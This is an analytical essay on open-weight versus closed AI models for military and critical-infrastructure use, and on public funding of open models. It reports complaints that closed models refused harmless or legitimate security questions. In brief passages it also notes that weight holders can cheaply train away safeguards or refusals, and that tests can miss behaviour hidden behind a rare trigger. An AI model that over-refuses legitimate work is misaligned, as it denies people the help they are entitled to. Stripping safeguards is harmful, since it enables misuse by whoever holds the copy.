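# Open-weight and closed AI models in defence and critical infrastructure, and the case for public funding of open models

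## Open-weight and closed models, and the ways a state can hold one

Developers release large AI models in two main ways. The developer of a closed model keeps the model private and sells access to it, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the model as files that anyone can download. Governments now have to choose between the two for military networks, cyber defence and critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, banking and telecoms whose failure would endanger a country's security, economy or public health. Some are also considering whether to fund open models with public money. Most states choose from a weak position because the United States and China host nearly all the developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given date), and everyone else has to obtain such models from them.

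### Weights, training, inference and fine-tuning

A model of this kind consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with an input to produce an output. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe the weights as the parameters that set how much importance the model gives to different aspects of its input. The weights are set automatically during training. A computer starts from arbitrary values, has the model predict a piece of text, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this across an enormous body of data. Training is very expensive, and the weights are its product.

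The Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (*China Focus*, 2026). At one byte per parameter, it would take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a portable disk drive.

Inference, the use of a trained model to get outputs, takes far less computing than training, but a model as large as K3 still needs a cluster of specialised chips, and every additional user adds to the load. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Once Moonshot had published the weights, other companies could run K3 on their own machines. A state has inference sovereignty if it can run capable models on hardware it controls, whoever trained them.

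Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model to fit it to a task. The American legal-AI company Harvey trained K3 for about two months in roughly 1,750 simulated legal work settings. Wu (2026), in *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, a Xinhua survey of foreign products built on Chinese weights, writes that the resulting model fully completed nearly twice as many general legal assignments as the original K3. A defence ministry could do the same with maintenance manuals or signals reports. Anyone with the weights can also cheaply train away a model's safeguards, which developers build in to stop it from helping with harmful acts. Özcan and colleagues add that users sometimes weaken safeguards by accident, and that standard tests often miss the damage. A ministry that adapts a model therefore has to test it again.

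### What "open" covers

The word "open" causes much confusion because a developer can publish some parts of a model and withhold others. *AI openness*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), divides these parts into code, documentation and data, and treats openness as a spectrum. One developer may publish the code for running a model but withhold the weights, while another may publish the weights with little documentation and a restrictive licence.

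In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) proposed four labels for free releases:

- Open Source AI with Open Data comes with weights, training code, deployment code (the code for running the model) and the full training data.
- Open Source AI comes with the same code and weights, but the developer may describe the training data where law or technology prevents sharing it.
- Open Weights AI comes with weights and deployment code, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute them.
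- Weights Available AI comes with the same files, under a licence that restricts use by purpose, place or commercial scale.

Most writers use "open-weight" more loosely, for any model whose weights the public can download, and most of the security debate concerns models that are open in this sense. A fully open model, at the top of the G7 scale, is one whose developer publishes the weights, the training data, the code and a record of the training, so that others could in principle rebuild it. A headline that calls a model "open source" is a poor guide to whether it is fully open. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that "open source", when applied to AI, mostly means open weights, and the same is true in a lot of Western coverage.

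Licences matter to a defence ministry because a restriction on use may rule out military work by a government that intends to comply. They do little to stop anyone else. Özcan and colleagues cite a case in which Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's open-weight models even though the licence prohibited military use. A developer also cannot recall weights after publishing them, and people share and modify copies.

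### Four ways to hold a model

The split between open and closed models leaves out two arrangements that matter a great deal to governments. A state can have a closed model installed inside its own network, or own weights that it never publishes. The table shows who has which powers under each arrangement.

| How the state uses the model | Who can inspect it | Who can change it | Who can switch it off | Who can see the data |
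|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model rented over the internet | The developer; the state can only test it from outside | The developer, at any time | The developer; the state can stop using it | The state and the company that runs the servers, within the contract |
| Closed model installed in a government network | The developer; the state as far as the contract allows | The developer, through updates that the state installs; the state if the contract permits fine-tuning | The state; the developer can end the licence or withhold updates | The state, and any developer staff it admits |
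| Weights the state owns but does not publish | The state and anyone it admits | The state | The state | The state |
| Published weights, run on the state's own machines | Anyone | Anyone, in their own copy | Each holder, for its own copy only | Whoever runs the copy |

How much control a developer keeps over a closed model on a government network depends mostly on the contract and on how the network is connected. If the network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or other outside networks, the developer cannot remotely change or stop the model. However, the developer could have built in a licence key that expires, and a model that gets no updates falls behind newer ones within months.

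A state that holds a model's weights can run any test it likes, as often as it likes, without the developer watching, and can measure what happens inside the model as it works. But nobody can tell how a model will behave just by reading trillions of numbers, so "inspect" is also too strong a word. To learn what went into the model, the state would need the training data as well, which only a fully open release supplies.

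A developer's ability to monitor how a rented model is used worries ministries that are customers, but it also helps the developer detect and stop hackers. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, studied open models in 2024. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* reports a comment from OpenAI describing how OpenAI and Microsoft detected and disrupted state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI argued that it could not have done this if the hackers had held the weights, because they would have run the models on their own hardware.

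Many arguments on this subject confuse holding a model's weights with publishing them. A state with a copy of the weights on its own machines controls shutdown, changes to the model and its own data, even if the weights are never published. Publishing them lets outside researchers examine the model, companies build on it and other governments adopt it, but it also lets attackers take a copy that can't be recalled. A general who wants a model that no company can turn off therefore has a reason to hold the weights, but would need a further reason to publish them. Similarly, evidence that criminals misuse released weights is an argument against publication, not against a government keeping a private copy.

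In practice, states that host no leading developer mostly depend on open-weight models if they want to hold the weights themselves. Such a state can download Kimi K3 without anyone's permission. To install a closed model, it needs the consent of the developer and possibly of the developer's government. To own unpublished weights of similar ability, it would have to train a model itself or find a seller. It can also fine-tune published weights on secret data and keep the result to itself, though an adversary can still study the original. If it uses an open-weight model through a commercial cloud, the cloud company can see much the same data, and cut off access in the same way, as a developer that rents out a closed model.

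### What the models do in defence and infrastructure

Which of these powers matters most depends on the job. An intelligence unit can use a language model to translate, summarise and sort far more reports than its analysts could read. Secrecy matters most here, because the material cannot leave the building. Soldiers who want a model to pick out vehicles in drone footage often have a poor radio connection, so the model has to run locally. NTIA listed target recognition as a likely military use of open models, and noted that such models are cheap and can work where networks are poor. A cyber-defence team can use a model to search its own software for flaws and draft repairs. Ability matters most for that job, because the attacker may have a better model.

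Operators of waterworks and power stations can use AI for anomaly detection. The software learns the normal pattern of pressures, valve positions and commands in the plant's control system and raises an alarm when the readings depart from it. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) makes anomaly detection a research priority for protecting industrial control systems.

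The dispute over who holds AI models mainly concerns large general-purpose ones, which can read intelligence reports, write code and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Small specialised models can often handle anomaly detection and image recognition, and few people dispute who holds them.

### Who publishes weights now

In 2024 NTIA listed Meta, Google, Microsoft, Stability AI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI as examples of developers that had published model weights. It named no Chinese developer. It also judged many American open models to be more advanced than most closed models from other countries.

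The main Chinese open-weight families today are Moonshot's Kimi, DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen and Z.ai's GLM. Wang (2026), in *China's GenAI race shifts to open source ecosystems*, presents them as the core of a Chinese strategy built on open releases. In *Kimi K3*, the AI newsletter Interconnects called Moonshot's model of that name the strongest open-weight release to date, and Moonshot followed it in November 2026 with the larger Kimi K3.1 Pro. Outside China, Mistral of France still publishes weights, and OpenAI released an open-weight family, GPT-OSS, in August 2025. Thinking Machines, a startup founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, made its debut with an open-weight model in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). On 1 December, Amazon released a model named Ergo, joining what Fried (2026), in *Amazon is entering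 the AI price wars*, described as a race to offer businesses far cheaper AI.

The most capable open-weight models are Chinese, judging by public tests, though their lead may be narrower on some kinds of work. The best evidence comes from a competitor. In its own launch comparison, Amazon (2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead of Ergo on three public tests, but Ergo ahead of every open rival on a private set of tasks from Amazon's businesses.

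The direction of borrowing between American and Chinese laboratories has changed too. In 2024 NTIA cited evidence that leading Chinese laboratories were copying the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama. By 2026, Wu reports, Thinking Machines was basing the architecture of its Inkling model largely on DeepSeek V3 and using Kimi K2.5 to generate some of its training data.

### American policy since 2024

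President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI asked the Commerce Department what to do about powerful models with public weights. NTIA, an agency within the department, took 332 public comments and published its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) the following July. The agency looked at marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It therefore recommended monitoring, in which the government would collect evidence, track how long capabilities take to pass from closed models to open ones, set thresholds, and be ready to restrict access.

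NTIA recognized a weakness in its own plan, which was that the evidence to justify a restriction might arrive only after someone had released the dangerous model, and a release cannot be recalled. The OECD has since pointed to another difficulty with marginal risk. If each release becomes the baseline for judging the next, tolerance for harm can gradually increase without anyone deciding that it should.

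President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, and the tone of policy moved from caution to encouragement. That July, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) left developers to decide whether to release their models, but called on the government to create "a supportive environment for open models". It argued that startups can build on open models without depending on a closed provider, that academic researchers need access to weights and training data, and that American open models could become world standards. It added that many businesses and governments hold sensitive data that they cannot send to a closed vendor. The first three reasons depend on publication, while the last is an argument for holding the weights. A closed model running in a government network could also meet that last need.

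The White House plan recommended five modest actions: improve the market for rented computing power, bring more private-sector resources into a federal pilot that serves researchers, make that pilot permanent, produce a new national research plan, and help smaller businesses adopt open models. None committed money to training an open model or dealt with defence.

Policy in 2026 has been less clear. An export directive in June concerned access to closed models. In early August the White House planned to exempt open models from its voluntary scheme for vetting advanced AI, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Eight days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) relayed reports that officials were preparing to include powerful open models after all. The White House finalised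 the scheme that month but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

The White House released the National Security Science & Technology Strategy on 18 August. It is the first document under that title since 1995, as Willrich (2026) noted in *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*. The strategy's appendix updates the official list of critical and emerging technologies, which has 14 areas. The "AI and autonomy" area has 12 subfields, including foundation models, autonomous command and control, and AI security. The document does not mention open weights, a gap that Stan (2026) pointed out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*.

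The omission probably means less than that headline suggests. The list sorts technologies by field, whereas open weights are a way of releasing a model, and closed weights aren't listed either. The list includes foundation models without distinguishing between the two, and the White House wrote that the subfields "are not meant to be comprehensive". The list still affects funding, because it directs agencies to give each area a dedicated focus in their research. Elsewhere in the strategy, the White House steers federal funds towards security needs that private investors have little incentive to meet. Anyone seeking public money for an open model can cite the line on foundation models, but no line that names open release as a goal. As of August, the White House science office had yet to deliver a separate plan it was due to produce for AI, which could include such a line.

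The Business Software Alliance has urged Congress to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that companies in every sector already benefit from them, in part through lower costs (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2 December 2026).

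## The case for open-weight models in defence and critical infrastructure

Supporters of open-weight models want armed forces and the operators of power grids, waterworks and banks to hold the weights of the models they depend on. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, set out most of the reasoning in its 2024 paper *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*. Proposals to limit the release of weights were then gaining support, and CSIS objected that the debate had ignored how such limits would affect the Pentagon's suppliers. It called its evidence preliminary. The subject became urgent in February 2026, when the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, the developer of the closed model Claude, over limits on military use.

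### A copy that no supplier can withdraw

A company that rents out a closed model can change the model or its terms of use, or refuse to serve a customer. James Marks, a retired major general who once led the US Army Intelligence Center, argues in *There’s a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems* (2026) that no military should accept this. He points out that commanders would refuse a weapon or communications network with a single point of failure. A military that holds a model's weights can keep running it whatever the developer later decides.

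In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, dated 9 March 2026, Jared Grogan goes further and claims that national security work requires open weights. Military contractors build their own systems on top of a developer's model, so if the developer withdraws the model in a dispute, those systems fail, even when their builders had no part in the dispute. An electricity company can't cut off an arms factory because it disapproves of the arms, and Grogan thinks an AI developer should have no more discretion than that. Grogan also worries that developers funded by investors could run out of money, and that many of their staff could not get security clearances. If the government runs published weights itself, it doesn't depend on the developer's finances, cooperation or staff clearances.

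The paper is weaker on whether governments require open weights. Grogan observes that the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI much like those it had just refused from Anthropic, and concludes that it objected to a supplier's discretion, not to the limits. But OpenAI kept a good deal of discretion, since the terms in its *Our agreement with the Department of War* let it run and update the safety software around its models. The Pentagon signed even though it could already download OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. Grogan also assumes that open models match closed ones on most tasks. If they don't, a government that insists on holding the weights gives up some capability in exchange for independence.

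The independence has limits too. A ministry that runs Kimi K3 could keep running it if Moonshot shut down, but it has no claim on the next version. It would also need chips, electricity and staff who can operate the model.

### Sealed networks and devices in the field

Militaries keep secrets on air-gapped networks, where they can't use a model rented over the internet. If a defence ministry holds a model's weights, it can run the model on any sufficiently powerful machine, including one on an air-gapped network. CSIS adds that the ministry might not need to certify an outside developer, because none would be involved in running the system.

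But closed models can also run on classified networks, so secrecy alone doesn't require open weights. Grogan acknowledges that Amazon was already offering Claude in its Secret and Top Secret cloud regions in November 2024. The US military later used Claude on classified networks through Maven, Palantir's military software, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

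A closed model comes with conditions. OpenAI's agreement covers only cloud use. The company will not supply versions without safety training or put its models on edge devices, meaning computers in the field such as those on drones or vehicles, because somebody might use them in autonomous lethal weapons. Another developer might agree to different terms, but a ministry that holds a model's weights does not have to ask the developer.

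The case for open-weight models is strongest in the field, where there may be no connection to a distant data centre. In Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (2025), Tadross of the AI company Scale AI describes a war against an enemy that can jam radio. Troops could not reach the mainland or even a forward post, so Scale AI looks for smaller models that fit on a laptop and can still speed up planning. A waterworks that cuts its outside connections during a cyberattack is in a similar position.

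Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that local models avoid the delay of sending data to the cloud and back. That delay can be a few tens of milliseconds, which Brookings considers too long for steering a search-and-rescue drone. The example applies better to small specialised systems than to large language models, which usually take longer than that to answer even when they run locally.

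Model size also limits the case for open weights in the field. Kimi K3 needs a cluster of specialised chips too large to fit in a truck. The models that fit are much smaller and less capable, so a force that wants a strong model at headquarters and a light one at the front will probably use two different models. It could hold the weights of the light one and rent the strong one.

### Testing and adapting with secret data

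A general-purpose model contains little information about a particular navy's maintenance codes or a particular enemy's radio habits. CSIS expects military models to need retuning, sometimes with government data, as conditions change. A ministry that has the weights can fine-tune the model inside a sealed network and test it there on real classified cases, without sending the data or test questions outside. It can repeat the process whenever the enemy does something new.

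An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines also controls when the model changes. CSIS noted that the performance of closed models had drifted over time. Such a change could invalidate six months of checks on how a model interprets alarms from a power station. If the operator's own copy starts to give bad answers, engineers can look for the cause inside the model as well as in its outputs.

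Refusals are another reason to adapt a model. Soldiers and security analysts have legitimate questions about explosives, pathogens and malicious code, subjects that developers train public models to avoid. Marks complains that Anthropic's Fable 5 declined harmless biology questions, including basic ones about mitochondria. Brookings cites a more relevant case. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, was analysing an intrusion, Claude models refused much of the work, and its staff turned to a version of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2.

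Both complaints concern products that developers sell to the public. A developer can prepare a different version for a government, and the Pentagon already uses closed models tuned for military work (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But a ministry that rents a model has to persuade the developer that a refusal is mistaken. A ministry that has the weights can decide for itself and train the refusal away that week, though it can also make the model worse without noticing.

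CSIS hoped that open models would serve uses that large companies neglect, such as searching documents by meaning. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers, and documents with similar meanings get similar numbers. An analyst can then find a report on "bridge damage" even if the report contains neither word. Open models led most performance rankings for this task in 2024. CSIS had no comparable results for military tasks, and recommended that the Pentagon compare open and closed models on the jobs it had in mind.

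### Competition to maintain the model

Armed forces keep equipment for decades and usually spend a great deal on repairs. If only the manufacturer has the drawings, no other company can bid for the repair work. CSIS's most original argument is that AI poses the same danger.

The Pentagon has learned to demand technical data along with the equipment it buys. CSIS cites the Army's choice of a new assault aircraft, a programme worth nearly $70 billion. The Army rejected a bid that was $3.6 billion cheaper because it did not fully meet the requirements for an open, modular design, and chose a company that offered full access to the data needed for maintenance. CSIS compares a model's weights to that data. If a contractor builds a logistics system on an open-weight model, a rival can later take over retuning the model. With a closed model, the rival needs the developer's cooperation, and the Pentagon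 may have to certify both companies before either can change anything.

The comparison is good but not exact. A competent firm can make a part from a package of aircraft drawings. With a model's weights, it can modify the model, but remaking it would take the training data, the code and a great deal of computing. A developer can narrow this gap by publishing more. Reflection AI, an American startup, released the weights of its Beam model in October 2026 with the recipes for the later stages of its training, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*.

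Competition among maintainers also doesn't guarantee competition among developers. CSIS acknowledged that well-resourced organisations had made many of the competitive open models, and that the cost of training favours large companies. It feared a repeat of the mergers that followed the "Last Supper" of 1993, a dinner at which Pentagon officials told defence executives that there would not be enough work for all of them. Open weights might help smaller firms by giving them models to build on. CSIS did not estimate the savings, but it asked for an estimate to be made.

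### Outside reviewers and the comparison with Linux

Advocates often point to open-source software, whose code anyone can read, change and share. The American military relies on it heavily. CSIS lists Army smartphones, Navy warships and missile-warning satellites that run on systems derived from Linux, the best-known open-source operating system. It also lists F-16s with AI on board that use Kubernetes, an open-source program for managing other software. By its figures, more than 96 percent of civil and military codebases contain open-source software.

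These examples show that a military can trust some software that anyone can download. They also show that secret work can build on public software, since contractors add classified parts to Linux without publishing them. CSIS expects open models to be used in the same way.

Open-weight models are harder to inspect than Linux. A programmer can find a faulty line in the Linux code, see why it is faulty and send in a correction, which the maintainers check and pass on to everyone. Nobody can read weights that way, so reviewers have to test the model. If they find a flaw, the usual remedy is more training, which can disturb other behaviour. Marks writes that militaries can audit open-weight systems for security, but such an audit consists of tests, which can miss behaviour that someone has hidden behind a rare trigger.

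Outside researchers can test a closed model through the developer's service, but open weights let them test a model without permission from a company that may dislike the results. This advantage mostly applies to the original model, because once a ministry has fine-tuned its copy on secret data, outsiders cannot examine the version that soldiers use. The ministry still benefits from public scrutiny of the original, but it has to check the fine-tuned version itself.

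Outside review is also the only one of these benefits that requires publication. A private copy would provide the rest, and a government could share it among competing contractors under a suitable licence. Owning a model does not by definition require openness, since Anthropic owns Claude and has never published its weights. Reflection's chief executive, Misha Laskin, claims otherwise in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026): "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it’s open."

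CSIS judged closed developers unlikely to hand over weights for other companies to modify, since the weights are what they sell. For most governments, the practical way to get a copy is therefore to use a model whose weights are published, even if they have no interest in anyone else having one. CSIS adds that a good open model gives a government more bargaining power with closed suppliers, because it has an alternative.

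### The July 2026 letter and its signatories

The day after Marks's article, Nvidia posted a joint letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July and signed by 25 companies and organisations. Nvidia and Microsoft led the letter, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, and that Anthropic did not join. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent any government limits on open weights.

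The signatories argue that open weights widen access, create competition and let customers control their own data. They ask policymakers to give startups and researchers more computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid premature restrictions. They concede that a developer loses control of weights after release and that altered copies are hard to trace. They reply that closed models also fail and suffer breaches, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

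Most of the signatories would profit from cheap, plentiful models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them and publishes its own family of models, Nemotron. Microsoft rents out computing power, as do Amazon and Google, and many users of open models will need to rent it. Palantir sells software that connects models to a customer's data, and gains if it can swap one model for another. Meta, Mistral and Reflection publish weights. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in startups that build on other people's models.

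The longer list of names in Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes SpaceX, the defence suppliers Defense Unicorns and EdgeRunner, and Siemens, Nokia and Cisco, whose equipment runs in factories and telecoms networks. The letter therefore has support from firms that know defence and infrastructure customers well. But it mentions the US military only once, as a user of open-source software, and gives no example of an open-weight model being used in a weapon, a command post or a power station.

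### What the Pentagon has signed and what it uses

On 1 May 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, which handle secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems.

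The Pentagon said it wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock", or dependence on a supplier that is hard to leave. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC that it had signed both proprietary and open-source providers to get "diversity of supply", and called open source "a new effort here at the department". The Pentagon could also get diversity by using several closed suppliers, and it signed more than one. Michael's reason therefore supports including open-weight models but doesn't show that the Pentagon prefers them.

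The list is also less diverse than it looks. Nvidia has invested in Reflection, and in June Reflection agreed to rent $6.3 billion of computing from SpaceX (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). Trouble at Nvidia or SpaceX could slow Reflection's next model, but the Pentagon could still use any model it had already copied, which is the advantage supporters claim for open weights.

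Reflection had not released a model when it signed its agreement with the Pentagon. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the defence secretary why the Pentagon had chosen the company. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, Warren (2026) also complained that Congress had seen almost nothing of the terms with any of the eight companies, and asked for the full text. Reflection released its model Beam in October, five months after the agreement. In the company's own tests, Beam scored about as well as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai had replaced with a newer version in August.

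Palantir plans to build custom models for US agencies from Nvidia's Nemotron and run them on air-gapped machines. According to Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments*, agencies and operators of critical infrastructure can train these models on their own data, keep improving them in use, and own the resulting weights. That would provide most of what CSIS asked for, including a model that a different contractor could in principle take over. Palantir would still supply the software that controls access to the data, so an agency could remain dependent on Palantir even if it no longer depended on a model developer. This description comes from a seller, and Nvidia names no agency that has put such a model into service.

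There is little public evidence of open-weight models in daily military use. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025), pointed to significant interest in GPT-OSS among the armed forces and contractors, but neither interest nor approval for a network means that a model is in use. When the May agreements were made public, some of the companies were still settling the details, and the Pentagon did not say when their models would be available.

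The models that officials describe using are closed. Michael said that by September the military had moved all its Maven work off Claude, and that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that GenAI.mil, the department's portal for unclassified work, added the two models alongside Google's Gemini at the end of August. Michael called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake, mainly because the leading developer changes so often, but so far the department has responded by adding more closed models.

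## The case for funding open models with public money

A ministry that runs an open-weight model depends on someone having published a good one, and it will need another when that model falls behind. Advocates of public funding argue that the state should pay for these models rather than leave them to companies. They rely on four premises: published weights are a public good, private developers supply too few of them because they cannot recover the cost, defence and critical infrastructure need a dependable supply, and public money can produce models that are good enough. The first three premises concern economics and strategy, and each is only partly true. Whether the last one holds depends on the record of public programmes and on what a competitive model costs.

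### Published weights as a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and the supplier can't stop anyone from using it. Street lighting is a common example. Published weights fit the definition closely, because any number of power companies can copy the same file without using it up, and nobody can stop them. Copying a closed model's weights would also cost very little, but the developer keeps them private and charges for access.

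*If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) calls large models "impure public goods" because people need computing and energy to use them, even when the weights are free. It compares such a model to a library whose books are free but whose collection has grown so large that readers have to hire a guide. If a state paid only for training, a water company without suitable machines or engineers would benefit little, while companies that rent out servers would benefit a good deal. The paper acknowledges that Meta and other publishers of weights would gain if the public also paid for inference.

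The benefits of published weights also cross borders, which makes it harder to say which state should pay. Suppose a model would cost $1 billion to train and be worth $300 million to each of ten countries. The benefits would total $3 billion, but any country that paid alone would lose $700 million, so each would prefer to wait for the others. This is a good argument for smaller states to share the cost, but a weaker one for a single state to fund a model that foreigners, including its rivals, could use for free.

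American advocates answer that foreign use is a benefit. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority because it would otherwise cede the global ecosystem to China. A country with no prospect of setting a world standard can't use that argument.

### Whether companies publish too little

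*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) draws the textbook conclusion that the market will supply too few open frontier models, because society gains far more from them than their developers do. *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, explains that once weights are public, any company with servers can sell access to the model, and competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. A price at that level covers inference but leaves nothing to pay for training.

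The think tank's main complaint is that American open releases are "voluntary and one-off", so software developers can't plan around the next one and start with Chinese models instead. The leading American laboratories do not publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of theirs. Tan, Vincent and colleagues add that a company such as Meta can at any time stop releasing models or attach stricter licences to later ones.

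But companies have their own reasons to publish weights. Nvidia and the cloud companies can recover the cost of training by selling chips and renting out computing, and a startup may publish a model to attract customers for its other services. None of them has to earn that money from the model itself, so the pricing argument does not show that they will stop. In the second half of 2026, Thinking Machines and Reflection released their first open-weight models without waiting for a public programme.

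Companies have also supplied the open models that people use most. In late May 2025, according to Tan and colleagues, Hugging Face users were downloading Meta's Llama 3.1-8B about 6 million times a month. Pythia, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, had 900,000 monthly downloads, and OLMo 2-7B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, had 29,000. Downloads are a crude measure, and these figures are old, but they suggest that nonprofits could not have replaced Meta if it had stopped publishing open models.

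There is no obvious worldwide shortage of open-weight models. Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026) cites figures from Vercel, an American company whose gateway passes developers' requests to many models. Open-weight models handled 54 percent of the text passing through the gateway on 25 August and a record 62 percent on 22 August, mainly because of Chinese models. Although Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in that result, and one gateway is only part of the market, the figures are hard to reconcile with a general shortage.

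American advocates point to a shortage of American open-weight models. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report that found no American open-weight model competitive at the price and performance that the market demands. The committees attributed the low prices of Chinese models partly to state support for loss-making developers. The usual economic advice is to accept a public good that another country's taxpayers are paying for. The reason to turn it down is security, so for the United States the second premise depends heavily on the third.

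Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a related case to Congress in September. He argued that Chinese firms distil American closed models and that more American open models are central to the response, as Revell (2026) reports in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*. New open models would give customers an alternative, but they would not by themselves stop the distillation, since the closed models could still be copied.

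### A dependable supply, and who needs it first

A ministry that downloads an open model has no guarantee that the developer will release a successor, repair flaws, or make the model work well in the ministry's own language. A public funder could require all three by contract, along with the training data and a record of the training. Tan, Vincent and colleagues note that the companies behind the most powerful open models still largely withhold both.

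In their foreword, the chairmen of the two House committees compare Chinese models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove, because people download them, adapt them and pass them on under other names.

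The comparison is a good reason to put infrastructure first. A small waterworks that chooses the cheapest model keeps the saving, while its customers bear most of the harm if the model fails. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Mark Montgomery, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, expects companies and utilities to ignore security in favour of a lower initial cost. Regulation could address this without a public model, and the House committees also recommend barring Chinese models from sensitive infrastructure work. But a ban would leave small operators to choose between a more expensive closed model and no model, unless someone offered an affordable substitute. A state that imposes the ban therefore has a stronger reason to fund that substitute.

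Defence has a different claim to public money because armed forces are part of the state. A government can buy them a model, just as it buys them ships, without showing that anyone else will benefit. Commercial developers may also neglect military needs, such as small models that work without a radio link. However, defence ministries have large budgets and can bargain with suppliers, as the Pentagon did with eight companies in May. The public-good argument is strongest for users who are numerous, poor and unable to bargain, so it fits municipal water companies much better than the Pentagon.

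Tan and colleagues give healthcare, education and law as examples of fields that need adaptable models, and they do not put defence or critical infrastructure first. A government that began with defence would probably get the money approved more easily, but it would be funding the customer that least needs the models to be published.

### Publishing a model or keeping it

The argument so far does not require a state to publish the models it pays for. The state could own the weights and lend copies to the armed forces and approved power companies, without making them available to criminals and foreign intelligence services. It could still publish the weights later.

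The main practical argument for publishing a model's weights is that it makes the model easier to distribute. A defence ministry has a limited number of contractors and already checks their staff, but water and electricity come from thousands of separate operators, many of them private and some very small. If a state lent each of them a secret model, it would have to check their security and watch for leaks, and one careless operator could still put the weights on the internet. Publishing the weights is simpler, and it also lets software companies build products for those operators without asking permission.

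Publishing a model's weights also protects a group of states from losing access to it. A country that relies on a partner's secret model has to trust the partner to keep supplying it, which is the dependence it was trying to escape. Once the weights are public, the partner cannot take them back after a quarrel or a change of government. Published weights would also remain available if the company that developed them were sold. *Airbus for AI* points to one such sale, in which the American chipmaker AMD bought Silo, a Finnish AI company that had received support from European public supercomputers.

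A state could publish a general model and withhold only the copy it has trained on classified reports. It could also use a new model privately for some months and publish it after testing, which may have revealed the most dangerous unexpected problems by then. Both arrangements give civilian operators free weights while the armed forces keep something that others lack. But after a delay, a model that was competitive when new may no longer be good enough to make anyone switch from a Chinese one.

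The reasons for publication are therefore good for infrastructure and for states that share a model, and rather weak for military use alone.

### What the proposals would pay for

The most direct proposal comes from the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models), which Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, started in August 2025. It calls for at least one American laboratory with more than 10,000 leading-edge chips to train open models. Such a laboratory would address the quality of American open models, but a donor or a group of companies could pay for it instead of taxpayers.

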